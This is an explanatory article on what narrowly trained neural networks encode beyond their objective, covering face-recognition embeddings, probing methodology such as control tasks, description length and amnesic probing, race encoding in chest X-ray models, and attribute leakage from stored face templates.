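# Do Narrow Training Objectives Limit What a Neural Network Represents?

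## Embeddings, training objectives and what it means to represent something

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Engineers usually train a network for one stated purpose, which can be as narrow as deciding whose face a photograph shows or whether a scene is indoors. The trained network often also carries information about its input that it wasn't trained to provide. Researchers in machine learning and privacy law ask how much of this information a network carries, why, and whether anyone can prevent it. Recently, developers who want AI models to lack certain dangerous knowledge have been asking the same questions.

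Face recognition is the standard case. Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, examined a network trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people, labeled only by identity. For every image, the trained network outputs 512 numbers. To test what information these numbers contain, the researchers took laser scans of 70 male and 70 female heads and rendered each from five angles under two kinds of light, which gave 1,400 controlled images. The network told the 140 people apart almost perfectly. Although training had supplied no labels for sex, lighting or angle, a simple linear classifier using only the 512 numbers also got the sex right 98.21% of the time and the lighting right 95.21% of the time, and it estimated the angle of the head with an average error of 6.34 degrees.

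### From photograph to embedding

In a network of this kind, an encoder turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers $z$, called the embedding, and a classifier turns $z$ into a score for each possible answer. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, write the model as $M = C \circ E$, with $z = E(x)$. The label $y$ is the correct answer for a training example, here the person's identity. The loss measures how far the model's answer is from the label, and training adjusts the encoder and classifier a little at a time to reduce it. A narrow objective has a loss that rewards a single kind of answer.

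In face recognition, the classifier can score only the people in the training set, but a passport gate must handle people who weren't in it. So after training, engineers discard the classifier, keep the encoder, and compare two faces by the angle between their embeddings, treating a small angle as a match. A biometric system stores one embedding, called a template, for each enrolled person.

An attribute is any property of the input other than the label, such as sex, age or head pose. Pose is also a nuisance attribute, meaning that it varies between photographs of the same person. The loss measures the error in the classifier's answers, so it only indirectly evaluates the embedding that people later store and transmit.

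### What the identity loss rewards

The most common choice is the softmax loss. For one photograph with embedding $z$, whose correct identity is $y$ out of $n$ people, it is

$$L_{\text{softmax}} = -\log \frac{e^{\,w_y \cdot z + b_y}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\,w_j \cdot z + b_j}}$$

Here $w_j$ is a learned list of numbers for person $j$, with as many entries as the embedding, and $b_j$ is a learned offset. The product $w_j \cdot z$ is large when the embedding points in the direction of $w_j$. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right person, and training minimises the average of $L$ over all photographs.

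The loss falls as the right person's score rises above everyone else's. Once that score is well ahead, there is little pressure to raise it further, since a photograph that the model assigns to the right person with 99.9% probability contributes a loss of only about 0.001. The formula has no terms for sex, pose or lighting. Encoding pose increases the loss only where it raises a wrong person's score relative to the right one's. Encoding sex usually will not increase the loss, because a person's sex does not change between photographs, and it may well reduce the loss by separating that person from about half of the alternatives.

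Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, objected that softmax does not explicitly push photographs of one person together, which hurts when pose or age differs a lot between them. Their loss drops the offsets and rescales every $z$ and $w_j$ to a fixed length, so that only the angle $\theta_j$ between them matters. It then adds a margin $m$ to the angle for the correct person:

$$L_{\text{ArcFace}} = -\log \frac{e^{\,s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{\,s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{\,s\cos\theta_j}}$$

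They set the scale $s$ to 64 and the margin to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. If a photograph's embedding lies 40 degrees from its own person's direction and 65 degrees from that of the only serious rival, the scores without the margin are 49 and 27, and the loss is practically zero. With the margin, the scores are 23 and 27 and the loss is about 3.8, so training keeps pulling the embedding towards its own person's direction. Once the embedding is 30 degrees from that direction, and still 65 degrees from the rival's, the loss is about 0.002 and the pull nearly stops.

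ArcFace therefore penalises nuisance attributes, but only up to a point. Deng and colleagues measured how much variation remains within each person's embeddings on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test collection of photographs of public figures. Under ArcFace, an embedding was on average 28 degrees from the centre of its own person's photographs, compared with 34 degrees under a comparable loss without the margin. The nearest other person's centre was about 67 degrees away. A spread of 28 degrees leaves ample room for embeddings to vary with head pose, and the researchers also found that differences in pose and age widen the angle between two photographs of the same person. The margin does not discourage the network from encoding sex, because even an ideal network that sent all photographs of a person to a single point could place men in one region and women in another without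 increasing its loss.

### Four things "represents" can mean

When researchers write that a network "represents" or "has learned" an attribute, they may be making any of four claims:

- The attribute is present in the embedding, however tangled. *Example: a photograph whose pixels someone has shuffled with a secret key still contains the sitter's age.*
- A simple model can read it. *Example: a weighted sum of a face network's 512 numbers gives the angle of the head.*
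- The network uses it for its own task. *Example: a network that recognises people by their bodies does worse when a black box covers the face.*
- Further training can quickly turn it into a capability. *Example: an age estimator with a new final stage starts to tell people apart.*

Within a single network, information can be present in one layer but easier to read from a later one. In *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to estimate how much information each layer of a face recogniser contains about identity, age, sex and pose. The estimate for identity rose steeply between the last pooling layer and the final layer. But the final layer is a function of the pooling layer, so it cannot contain more information about identity, by a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. Dhar and colleagues concluded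 that the information had become easier to extract. A failed attempt to read an attribute is therefore weak evidence that the attribute is absent. Most of the evidence on what networks encode comes from attempts to read attributes with probes, which are small models trained afterwards on a frozen embedding.

Attributes can also be read from face embeddings without using attribute labels. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) fitted a single linear map from the embeddings of face models trained to identify people to those of CLIP, a general model that matches images with text. They fitted it using only pairs of embeddings of the same image. A phrase such as "an old person" could then be used to search a gallery of face embeddings. On one dataset, the best face model scored 0.765 for search quality, where 1 is perfect. CLIP's own embeddings of the photographs scored 0.767,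 and a random map scored 0.289.

Testing whether a network uses the information that others can read from its embeddings takes an intervention. Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, studied four networks trained to recognise people from images of the whole body. Blacking out the face lowered accuracy on most measures, so the networks were using faces. Sex and camera angle were readable from all four embeddings, and more so from the more accurate networks. But when the researchers deleted the directions along which the embeddings varied most, the rate of correct first guesses rose in nearly every case. An embedding can therefore contain large components that interfere with the task it was trained for. The researchers did not establish what the deleted directions encoded, so the experiment cannot show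 that information about sex or camera angle was useless to the networks.

The claim about further training is the hardest to make precise, because further training can teach almost any network almost anything. *Position* (Marshalkin, 2026), which argues that age estimators do not process biometric data, illustrates the difficulty. Marshalkin works for Sumsub, which makes one of the age estimators tested. At a 1% false match rate on LFW, that estimator's best layer missed 27% of true matches, compared with 0.23% for an ArcFace network. When Marshalkin froze the estimator's features and trained a new final stage on a large collection of faces with identity labels, the miss rate fell to 2%.

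Much of this apparent hidden ability to recognise people must come from general visual features and from the new training itself, because a network trained to classify everyday objects went from 76% to 9% under the same treatment. SSR-Net, a very compact age estimator, only went from 95% to 81%. The Sumsub estimator still missed 67% of true matches when the two photographs were decades apart. Narrowly trained networks evidently differ a good deal in the information they make available.

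Song and Shmatikov's comparison is better suited to the question because it sets each re-purposed network against one trained from scratch on the same small dataset. They took a network trained to tell men from women and fine-tuned it to recognise individuals, using 2–10% as much data as the original training. It outperformed the network trained from scratch by 7 to 15 percentage points. They also took a network trained to predict patient mortality from medical records and re-purposed it to predict age. This one did about as well as its counterpart trained from scratch, with differences ranging from −1.2 to +0.4 points.

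### Restricting the objective and restricting the data

A narrow objective limits which answers lower the loss, while narrow data limits which examples the network is trained on. Face recognition combines a narrow objective with very broad data, since its millions of ordinary photographs cover a wide range of poses, ages and lighting. Language models have a broader basic objective, because predicting the next piece of text rewards knowledge of whatever the text is about. Developers who want a language model to be ignorant of a subject therefore mostly use data filtering, which removes documents about that subject before training.

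One small experiment by Song and Shmatikov suggests that restricting the training data may limit what a network represents less than one would expect. They trained classifiers to tell men from women using faces of a single race, then tried to predict race from the classifiers' embeddings of faces of four races. They were right 61–62% of the time, whichever race the classifier had been trained on. The figure was 62% for a classifier trained on all races, and always guessing the most common race would have scored 43%.

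The restriction removed variation in race from the training data, but the faces still showed skin, eyes and jaw shapes, and features that describe those presumably work on any face. Race could therefore be reconstructed from features that the network needed anyway. The same may not be true of a fact that appears only in a few technical documents, so the result does not extend to text without further evidence.

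### Why a narrow objective looked like protection

Networks trained to identify faces can retain information that the task does not require. Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, estimated the sideways angle of the head to within 9 degrees from two such networks. *Self-supervised learning of a facial attribute embedding from video* (2018) reports that, "contrary to popular belief", identity-trained networks retain facial attributes other than identity. The once widespread belief that a network keeps only what its task needs was reasonable, because a good face recogniser gives nearly the same answer for a frontal view and a profile, which suggests that it has discarded the difference.

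Engineers applied the same intuition in model partitioning, where a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting embedding to a server, which runs the rest. This spreads the computing load, and its proponents also presented it as a privacy measure. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*. A user who sends a photograph to prove their identity also lets the provider infer their race, and sending only an embedding supposedly prevents this.

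The provider can attack this arrangement by running the encoder on its own photographs, for which it knows the attribute, and training a model to predict the attribute from the embedding. Song and Shmatikov tried this on a network trained only to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. Using its last layer, they picked the right scene type from 365 options 31% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing. Some researchers responded by asking for more than a narrow objective. They wanted embeddings to reveal only what the task requires, which is called the least-privilege principle.

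The law also gave reason for hope, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows the collection of personal data only for "specified, explicit, and legitimate purposes", and a training objective looks like a purpose written in mathematics. Marshalkin's paper shows how far a company can rely on that resemblance. Article 9 of the regulation restricts biometric data processed for the purpose of identifying someone, but Article 4(14) defines biometric data by whether it *allows* identification. In 2022 the British data protection regulator decided that age estimation by the company Yoti fell outside the Article 9 restriction because its purpose was not to identify anyone. The regulator left open whether the data met the definition of biometric data.

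Marshalkin would also settle that question in the industry's favour, arguing that a recogniser built on an age estimator's features is a new system, and that the deployed estimator discards those features within milliseconds. This is persuasive as long as the features stay inside the estimator. It fails when a phone sends them to a server, because whoever receives them has time to train a new final stage on them. Song and Shmatikov think the purpose of *learning* cannot be regulated at all, because nobody can list everything a trained network might later do. They want regulators to monitor how people apply models instead.

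Developers of general-purpose AI models want them to be good at biology or chemistry without helping anyone build a weapon. Leaking embeddings matter little here, because a user can just ask the model a question and judge the answer. The harder problem is a user who has a copy of the model and can train it further. A model that answers badly today may need only a few hours of training to answer well, or it may need nearly as much as a model trained from scratch. A model's tamper resistance is the amount of further training it takes to restore a missing capability.

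## How researchers test what a network encodes

A probe takes little compute to train and often scores well. But its score depends on the probe and the test data as well as the embedding, so it means little without the right comparisons.

### A probing experiment from start to finish

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, asked whether networks trained to detect disease also encode a patient's race. They trained a network to recognise 14 conditions in X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, then froze it so that later training could not change what it encoded. They removed the final layer and used the rest of the network to turn each X-ray into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. They then trained a new final layer, the probe, to predict patients' self-reported race from weighted sums of those numbers.

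The researchers trained the probe on some patients and tested it on others. Their sample has about three X-rays per patient, so if the same patient had appeared in both sets, the probe could have identified the patient and repeated the label. With face embeddings, this mistake would invalidate the test, because the encoder is designed to make photographs of the same person easy to match. A probe could then appear to predict almost any fact about a person from their face, even whether their house number is odd.

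Plain accuracy is also hard to interpret. White patients account for 78% of the CheXpert images, so a probe that always predicts "White" is 78% accurate. Glocker and colleagues therefore reported the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

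To see how much the disease training contributed, they repeated the experiment with three other encoders. One had learned to detect disease from White patients only, one had learned to classify everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection, and one was untrained and contained only random numbers. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, had already trained whole networks to predict race directly from the CheXpert X-rays, which provides a comparison with the raw input.

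| What the race prediction is based on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding from the disease network | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Embedding from the disease network trained on White patients | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Embedding from the ImageNet network | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Embedding from the untrained network | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The X-ray itself (Gichoya and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

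Race was just as readable from the embeddings of the ImageNet network, which had never seen an X-ray, so the 0.78 doesn't show that the disease network learned about race while learning about disease. Even the untrained network did much better than chance, because some of the information in an image survives being passed through random weights. The X-ray itself allows far better predictions than any of the embeddings, so the disease network had made race harder to read. Training on White patients alone made no difference, much as Song and Shmatikov found with their single-race face classifiers.

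### When the score comes from somewhere else

A probe may also succeed by detecting a different attribute that is correlated with the one it is meant to detect. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) examined networks that predict a patient's age, sex and race from ultrasound videos of the heart. Age and sex predictions generalized to other hospitals. Race predictions were less accurate and generalized poorly, and they seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations.

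Gichoya and colleagues tested that explanation for X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. A model given age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65, while networks given the images exceeded 0.95. The obvious candidates therefore don't explain the networks' accuracy, though a correlate that nobody recorded still could. The researchers never identified the feature their networks used. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't recognize them as X-rays.

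Another possibility is that a powerful probe learns the attribute by itself and needs the embedding only to tell its inputs apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They worked with ELMo, an early language model that produces an embedding for each word in a sentence, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 options at random and kept that assignment wherever the word occurred. ELMo had no reason to encode these arbitrary labels, so a probe could learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as

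$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose one probe predicts an attribute with 97% accuracy and random labels with 92%, while a second probe scores 95% and 70%. The first probe's 97% is weak evidence that the embedding encodes the attribute, because a probe that can learn 92% of a meaningless labelling would probably have done well on any attribute. The second probe's 95% is stronger evidence because that probe is much worse at memorising, so more of its accuracy must come from a regularity in the embedding.

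In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26. A small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Both probes used the same embeddings, so low selectivity is a reason to distrust the probe and doesn't show that the attribute is missing from the embeddings. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not help.

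Two layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), and nearly as accurate on an untrained version of the network (96.3%). But selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. The second-layer probes apparently relied less on recognising individual words.

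This control works only when words in the test data also occur in the training data. If a probe for faces is tested on new people, it can predict their random labels no better than chance. Splitting the data by person therefore serves much of the same purpose, but it does not address the problem of correlated attributes.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them around the shortcuts a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states of a language model would work when transplanted. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the chain. As one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed that control,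 by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions a more basic assumption, that a control score reflects the probe alone, since a good embedding might make even random labels easier to learn. The paper used prompts to a language model as the probe, which scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that would make it the least selective of the probes compared, which contradicted the paper's other evidence.

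### Charging for effort

If a probe can reach high accuracy by brute force, one remedy is to measure the effort it needed as well. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as sending a message. Alice knows the embeddings and attributes of $n$ inputs, and she wants to send the attributes in as few bits as possible to Bob, who knows only the embeddings. If they share a probe that gives the correct attribute $a_i$ the probability $p(a_i \mid z_i)$, sending it takes $-\log_2 p(a_i \mid z_i)$ bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct.

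Bob doesn't have the probe at the start, however, so the cost of the probe has to count too. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice sends the attributes in blocks that end at inputs $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. She sends the first block without any probe. After each block, both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block. With $K$ possible values of the attribute, the total is

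$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \; \sum_{i=t_{s-1}+1}^{t_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{s-1}(a_i \mid z_i)}$$

where $p_{s-1}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_{s-1}$ inputs. Take 1,000 photographs and an attribute that half of them have. Without embeddings, the message costs 1,000 bits. If the probe needs 100 examples before it gives every correct answer a probability of 95%, the message costs 100 bits plus 900 times 0.074, or about 167 bits. If it needs 800 examples, the cost is about 815 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the attribute is far easier to learn from the embedding in the first case.

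Voita and Titov's other version, the variational code, charges for the probe directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = KL(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(a_i \mid z_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over the probe's parameters $\theta$ that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The $KL$ term measures how far training has moved $\beta$ from $\alpha$, which gives the number of bits needed to describe the trained probe.

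They tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's lowest layer, which encodes words without their context, a probe was 93.7% accurate on real part-of-speech labels and 96.3% accurate on random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random labels better. The variational code needed 163 kilobits for the real labels and 267 for the random ones, and the online code gave the same ordering. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight cases, but description length was never shorter for them. Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech test, the trained network reached 97.8% accuracy with a description length of 209 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 273 kilobits for the untrained one.

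### Information that a given observer can use

A different approach is to decide beforehand which probes are allowed. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains about an attribute $A$ after seeing the embedding $Z$ is the average loss of the best predictor in the set:

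$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[z](a)\right]$$

The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with having no embedding:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to A) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid Z)$$

For an attribute that half the people have, the uncertainty without an embedding is 1 bit. If the best permitted probe gives each correct answer a probability of 95%, 0.07 bits of uncertainty remain, so the usable information is 0.93 bits. Usable information is one way to measure leakage, which is how much seeing the embedding improves guesses about an attribute. If the set of permitted probes $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers. For restricted sets, Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation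 error. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is larger for richer sets.

Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. The encrypted text contains all the information in the plain text, in the ordinary sense of information, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of it. Decryption makes the information usable. Processing can therefore increase usable information, though it can't increase the ordinary kind. This is how identity could become easier to read in the final layer of Dhar and colleagues' face network.

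A low probe score shows only that one kind of probe failed with a given amount of data. For example, the researchers in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) took embeddings from models of atoms and molecules and subtracted everything that a linear model could predict from chemical composition. They then tried to recover average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from what remained. A linear probe explained none of the variation in mass, while a probe built from decision trees explained 68% to 95%.

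The paper treats the higher figures as inflated and recommends linear probes. This makes sense for measuring what a linear model can extract from an embedding. For privacy, the conclusion should be the opposite, since someone who steals a database of embeddings can use decision trees.

A linear probe can miss a linearly encoded attribute when there are too few examples. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that control tasks check only whether a positive result is trustworthy, and derives a detectability threshold for deciding when a negative result is informative. Researchers who report that an embedding lacks an attribute should state how weak a signal their test could have detected.

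### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

None of these measures shows whether the network relies on an attribute. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected 69,652 training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks tell the answers apart. They then probed the sentence embeddings for tense, using ordinary sentences in both tenses.

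The probes were right 78–83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They scored 80–83% on networks trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the networks' initial word embeddings, learned in earlier training on a large body of text. When the networks started from random word embeddings, the probes scored only 61–63%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training data. A probe's score may therefore reflect an earlier stage of training more than the task the researcher is studying.

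The researchers also tried an artificial task in which the network compared the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" elsewhere in half of the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it had nothing to do with the answer. Smaller encoders retained less information about it but did the main task equally well.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, uses the properties encoded in its embeddings. They deleted properties from the embeddings and measured how well BERT's final layer could then predict words. To delete a property, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this with new probes until none could beat always guessing the most common label. The new probes are needed because several directions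 may carry the same property. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether a network needs a property.

Deleting anything might do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted equal numbers of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (majority guess) | Word prediction, intact | Property deleted | Random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
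| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% (32%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes easily read both part of speech and the start of a phrase, but the network's predictions depend heavily on part of speech and apparently not at all on where a phrase starts. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because deleting them meant removing 738 directions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage.

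Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of deletion, though six is a small sample. The figures in the table are for words that BERT could see. When the words were hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while random deletions lowered it to 57.5%. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly.

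### Race in disease detectors

The same question matters in medicine, where a network that relied on race might miss disease more often in some groups. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race from X-rays, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. The researchers also probed a network trained to detect disease, found that it encoded race, and warned that such models might use it.

Glocker and colleagues replied that a positive probe result is necessary for that conclusion but not sufficient, because two tasks can use the same features and weight them differently. For example, race can be predicted from the ImageNet network's features, but nobody would say the network uses race to classify photographs. A negative result would be more informative here because only one linear layer follows the embedding in these networks. If a well-powered linear probe couldn't predict race from the embedding,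 the final layer couldn't be using race either.

To look for signs that a disease-detection network used the information it encoded, Glocker and colleagues trained a second network on disease, race and sex together. The joint network detected disease about as well as the disease-only network. Race could be predicted from it much more accurately, by an average of 0.17 AUC, so the disease-only network had encoded race much less strongly than it could have. In the joint network, the directions that best separated the races also differed from the one that best separated the sick from the healthy.

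When the researchers then balanced the test images for race, age and disease, the differences between racial groups in how well the network ruled out disease largely disappeared. But the network remained somewhat worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients, and some statistical tests still linked race to its outputs. The researchers found no strong evidence that the network used race, but they could not exclude weak use.

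Other researchers draw a closer connection between encoding and unfairness. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) finds age, race and sex in the embeddings of networks for X-ray, skin and eye images, and argues that encoding them leads to unequal performance. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes measuring how closely the strength of encoding correlates with unfairness. That correlation is better evidence of a link than a single probe score.

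In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the connection between encoding and linear use on 230,697 X-rays. They used six pretrained image models, four trained on everyday images and two on medical ones. For each of 24 attributes, they subtracted the part of the embedding that the attribute predicts linearly, retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings, and measured how much its AUC fell.

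| Attribute | AUC of a probe for it | Average loss in detecting findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The losses depended mostly on how strongly an attribute was associated with the finding in the patients' records, which explained about half of the variation in losses. The attribute's readability explained very little more. Performance differed between racial groups by 0.071 AUC on average, and removing race from the embeddings only reduced this gap to 0.070.

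These results count against the idea that a model treats patients unequally because it encodes race, but they have two limits. First, Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so it could compensate with correlated features, whereas Elazar and colleagues left BERT's final layer unchanged. Second, the removal was only linear, and a small neural network could still predict sex from the altered embeddings with an AUC of 0.97, and race with an AUC of 0.91.

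## What face-recognition embeddings reveal about a person

A face-recognition database may store no photographs, only one embedding per person. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much a thief could learn from those embeddings. It tested 113 attribute labels, from sex and age to neckties and narrow eyes, while earlier studies had tested a few attributes at a time.

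### A survey of 113 labels

The researchers ran two pretrained face recognisers, FaceNet and ArcFace, on two collections of celebrity photographs. FaceNet outputs 128 numbers per face, and ArcFace outputs 512. CelebA, the first collection, has over 200,000 images with 40 yes-or-no labels each, and LFW, the second, has about 13,000 images with up to 73 labels each. Labels that appear in both collections, such as sex and eyeglasses, count twice in the total of 113.

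They trained the probes on 70% of the people in each collection and tested them on the other 30%. Each probe was a neural network with a shared layer and a separate branch for every attribute, so it could pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faces with the attribute and its accuracy on faces without it. Guessing scores 50%, however rare the attribute is.

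They also wanted to know how readable an attribute is under good conditions, without blur or awkward camera angles. To find the easier cases, they ran the probe 100 times on each embedding, switching off a different random half of its units each time. If $x_i$ is the probability that run $i$ gives to the predicted answer, and $m$ is the number of runs, their reliability score is

$$\text{rel} = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |x_i - x_j|$$

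The first term is higher when the runs are confident, and the second subtracts for disagreement between them. If every run gives 0.9, the score is 0.45. If half give 1.0 and half give 0.8, it is 0.40. The researchers then calculated balanced accuracy twice, once on all test faces and once on the half with the highest scores, and sorted the labels into three classes:

- Easily predictable (39 labels): above 90% on all test faces.
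- Predictable (35 labels): above 90% only on the more reliable half.
- Hardly predictable (39 labels): below 90% on both.

As the researchers point out, a low score doesn't mean that the attribute is absent. These are some of the balanced accuracies on all test faces:

| Attribute | CelebA, FaceNet | CelebA, ArcFace | LFW, FaceNet | LFW, ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98.9% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 83.9% |
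| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 90.0% |
| Grey hair | 93.0% | 91.1% | 98.8% | 88.4% |
| Lipstick | 92.8% | 91.4% | 98.5% | 75.9% |
| Bushy eyebrows | 83.4% | 78.5% | 96.3% | 83.8% |
| Brown hair | 76.5% | 75.9% | 81.5% | 71.9% |
| Narrow eyes | 66.5% | 60.7% | 77.1% | 66.2% |
| Oval face | 63.4% | 61.9% | 82.7% | 71.6% |

Only LFW has labels for race. The probe predicted the labels "Asian", "Black" and "White" from FaceNet embeddings with balanced accuracies of 95% to 97%.

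### The gap between the two networks

The researchers assigned the classes using FaceNet's scores. If they had used ArcFace's scores, only ten CelebA labels and no LFW labels would have exceeded 90% on all test faces. Leaked ArcFace embeddings would still be a privacy risk. Probes can predict a person's sex from them with 98.4% accuracy on CelebA and 83.9% on LFW, so the information is almost certainly in the embeddings and the LFW probe failed to learn to extract it.

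LFW gave the probe fewer than 10,000 training images, which is a small number for this purpose, and ArcFace embeddings have four times as many numbers as FaceNet's. Terhörst and colleagues flagged 15 LFW labels as having too few examples to be meaningful, but the totals still include them. "Round face" is classed as predictable, although the test set contained only three round faces.

The reliability scores also point to a failed probe. Accuracy should rise when only the more reliable half of the predictions count, but for ArcFace on LFW it often fell, for example from 63% to 54% for the label "Black" and from 70% to 57% for heavy makeup. In *TEMPER*, a paper on template protection, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that ArcFace embeddings reveal sex and ethnicity, and try to remove both.

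The gap on CelebA is more informative, because the probe had plenty of data there. It averages only 2.7 points across the 40 labels, but it is 8.4 points for smiling, 7.0 for an open mouth and 6.7 for eyeglasses, compared with 0.5 for sex. ArcFace's margin should produce roughly this pattern, because it penalises only differences between photographs of one person. Terhörst and colleagues also attribute the gap to the margin, but they argue more generally that it distorts the embedding space and makes any pattern harder to learn.

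### Why hair was easier to read than face shape

Apart from sex and other demographic attributes, the easiest attributes to read from the embeddings were mostly hair, beards and accessories, which a good recogniser is supposed to ignore. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the shape of the face, eyes, nose and mouth to be easiest because people are recognisable by them.

Part of the explanation is that the labels for face shape are poor, because whether someone has an oval face, for example, is a matter of opinion. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labeled 1,000 CelebA images. They disagreed on 3 images for eyeglasses and 23 for sex, but on 466 for oval face, 490 for pointy nose and 512 for high cheekbones, about as many as if they had flipped coins.

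Wu and colleagues then checked CelebA's own labels, using 5,068 pairs of images that show the same photograph with small edits, such as a change in brightness. The labels for pointy nose differed in 860 pairs and those for eyeglasses in 10. They converted these counts into an inconsistency score, where 0 means consistent and 1 means no better than random. All 13 CelebA labels in the easily predictable class score below 0.15, and 8 of the 12 in the hardly predictable class score above 0.2. Inconsistent labels limit how accurately any probe can predict them.

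LFW's labels have a different problem: they came from an automatic classifier. For a follow-up paper, *MAAD-Face* (Terhörst, Fährmann et al., 2020), three people checked a sample of labels and agreed with 85% of CelebA's but only 72% of LFW's. Most of the faces labeled "attractive man" in LFW were women's.

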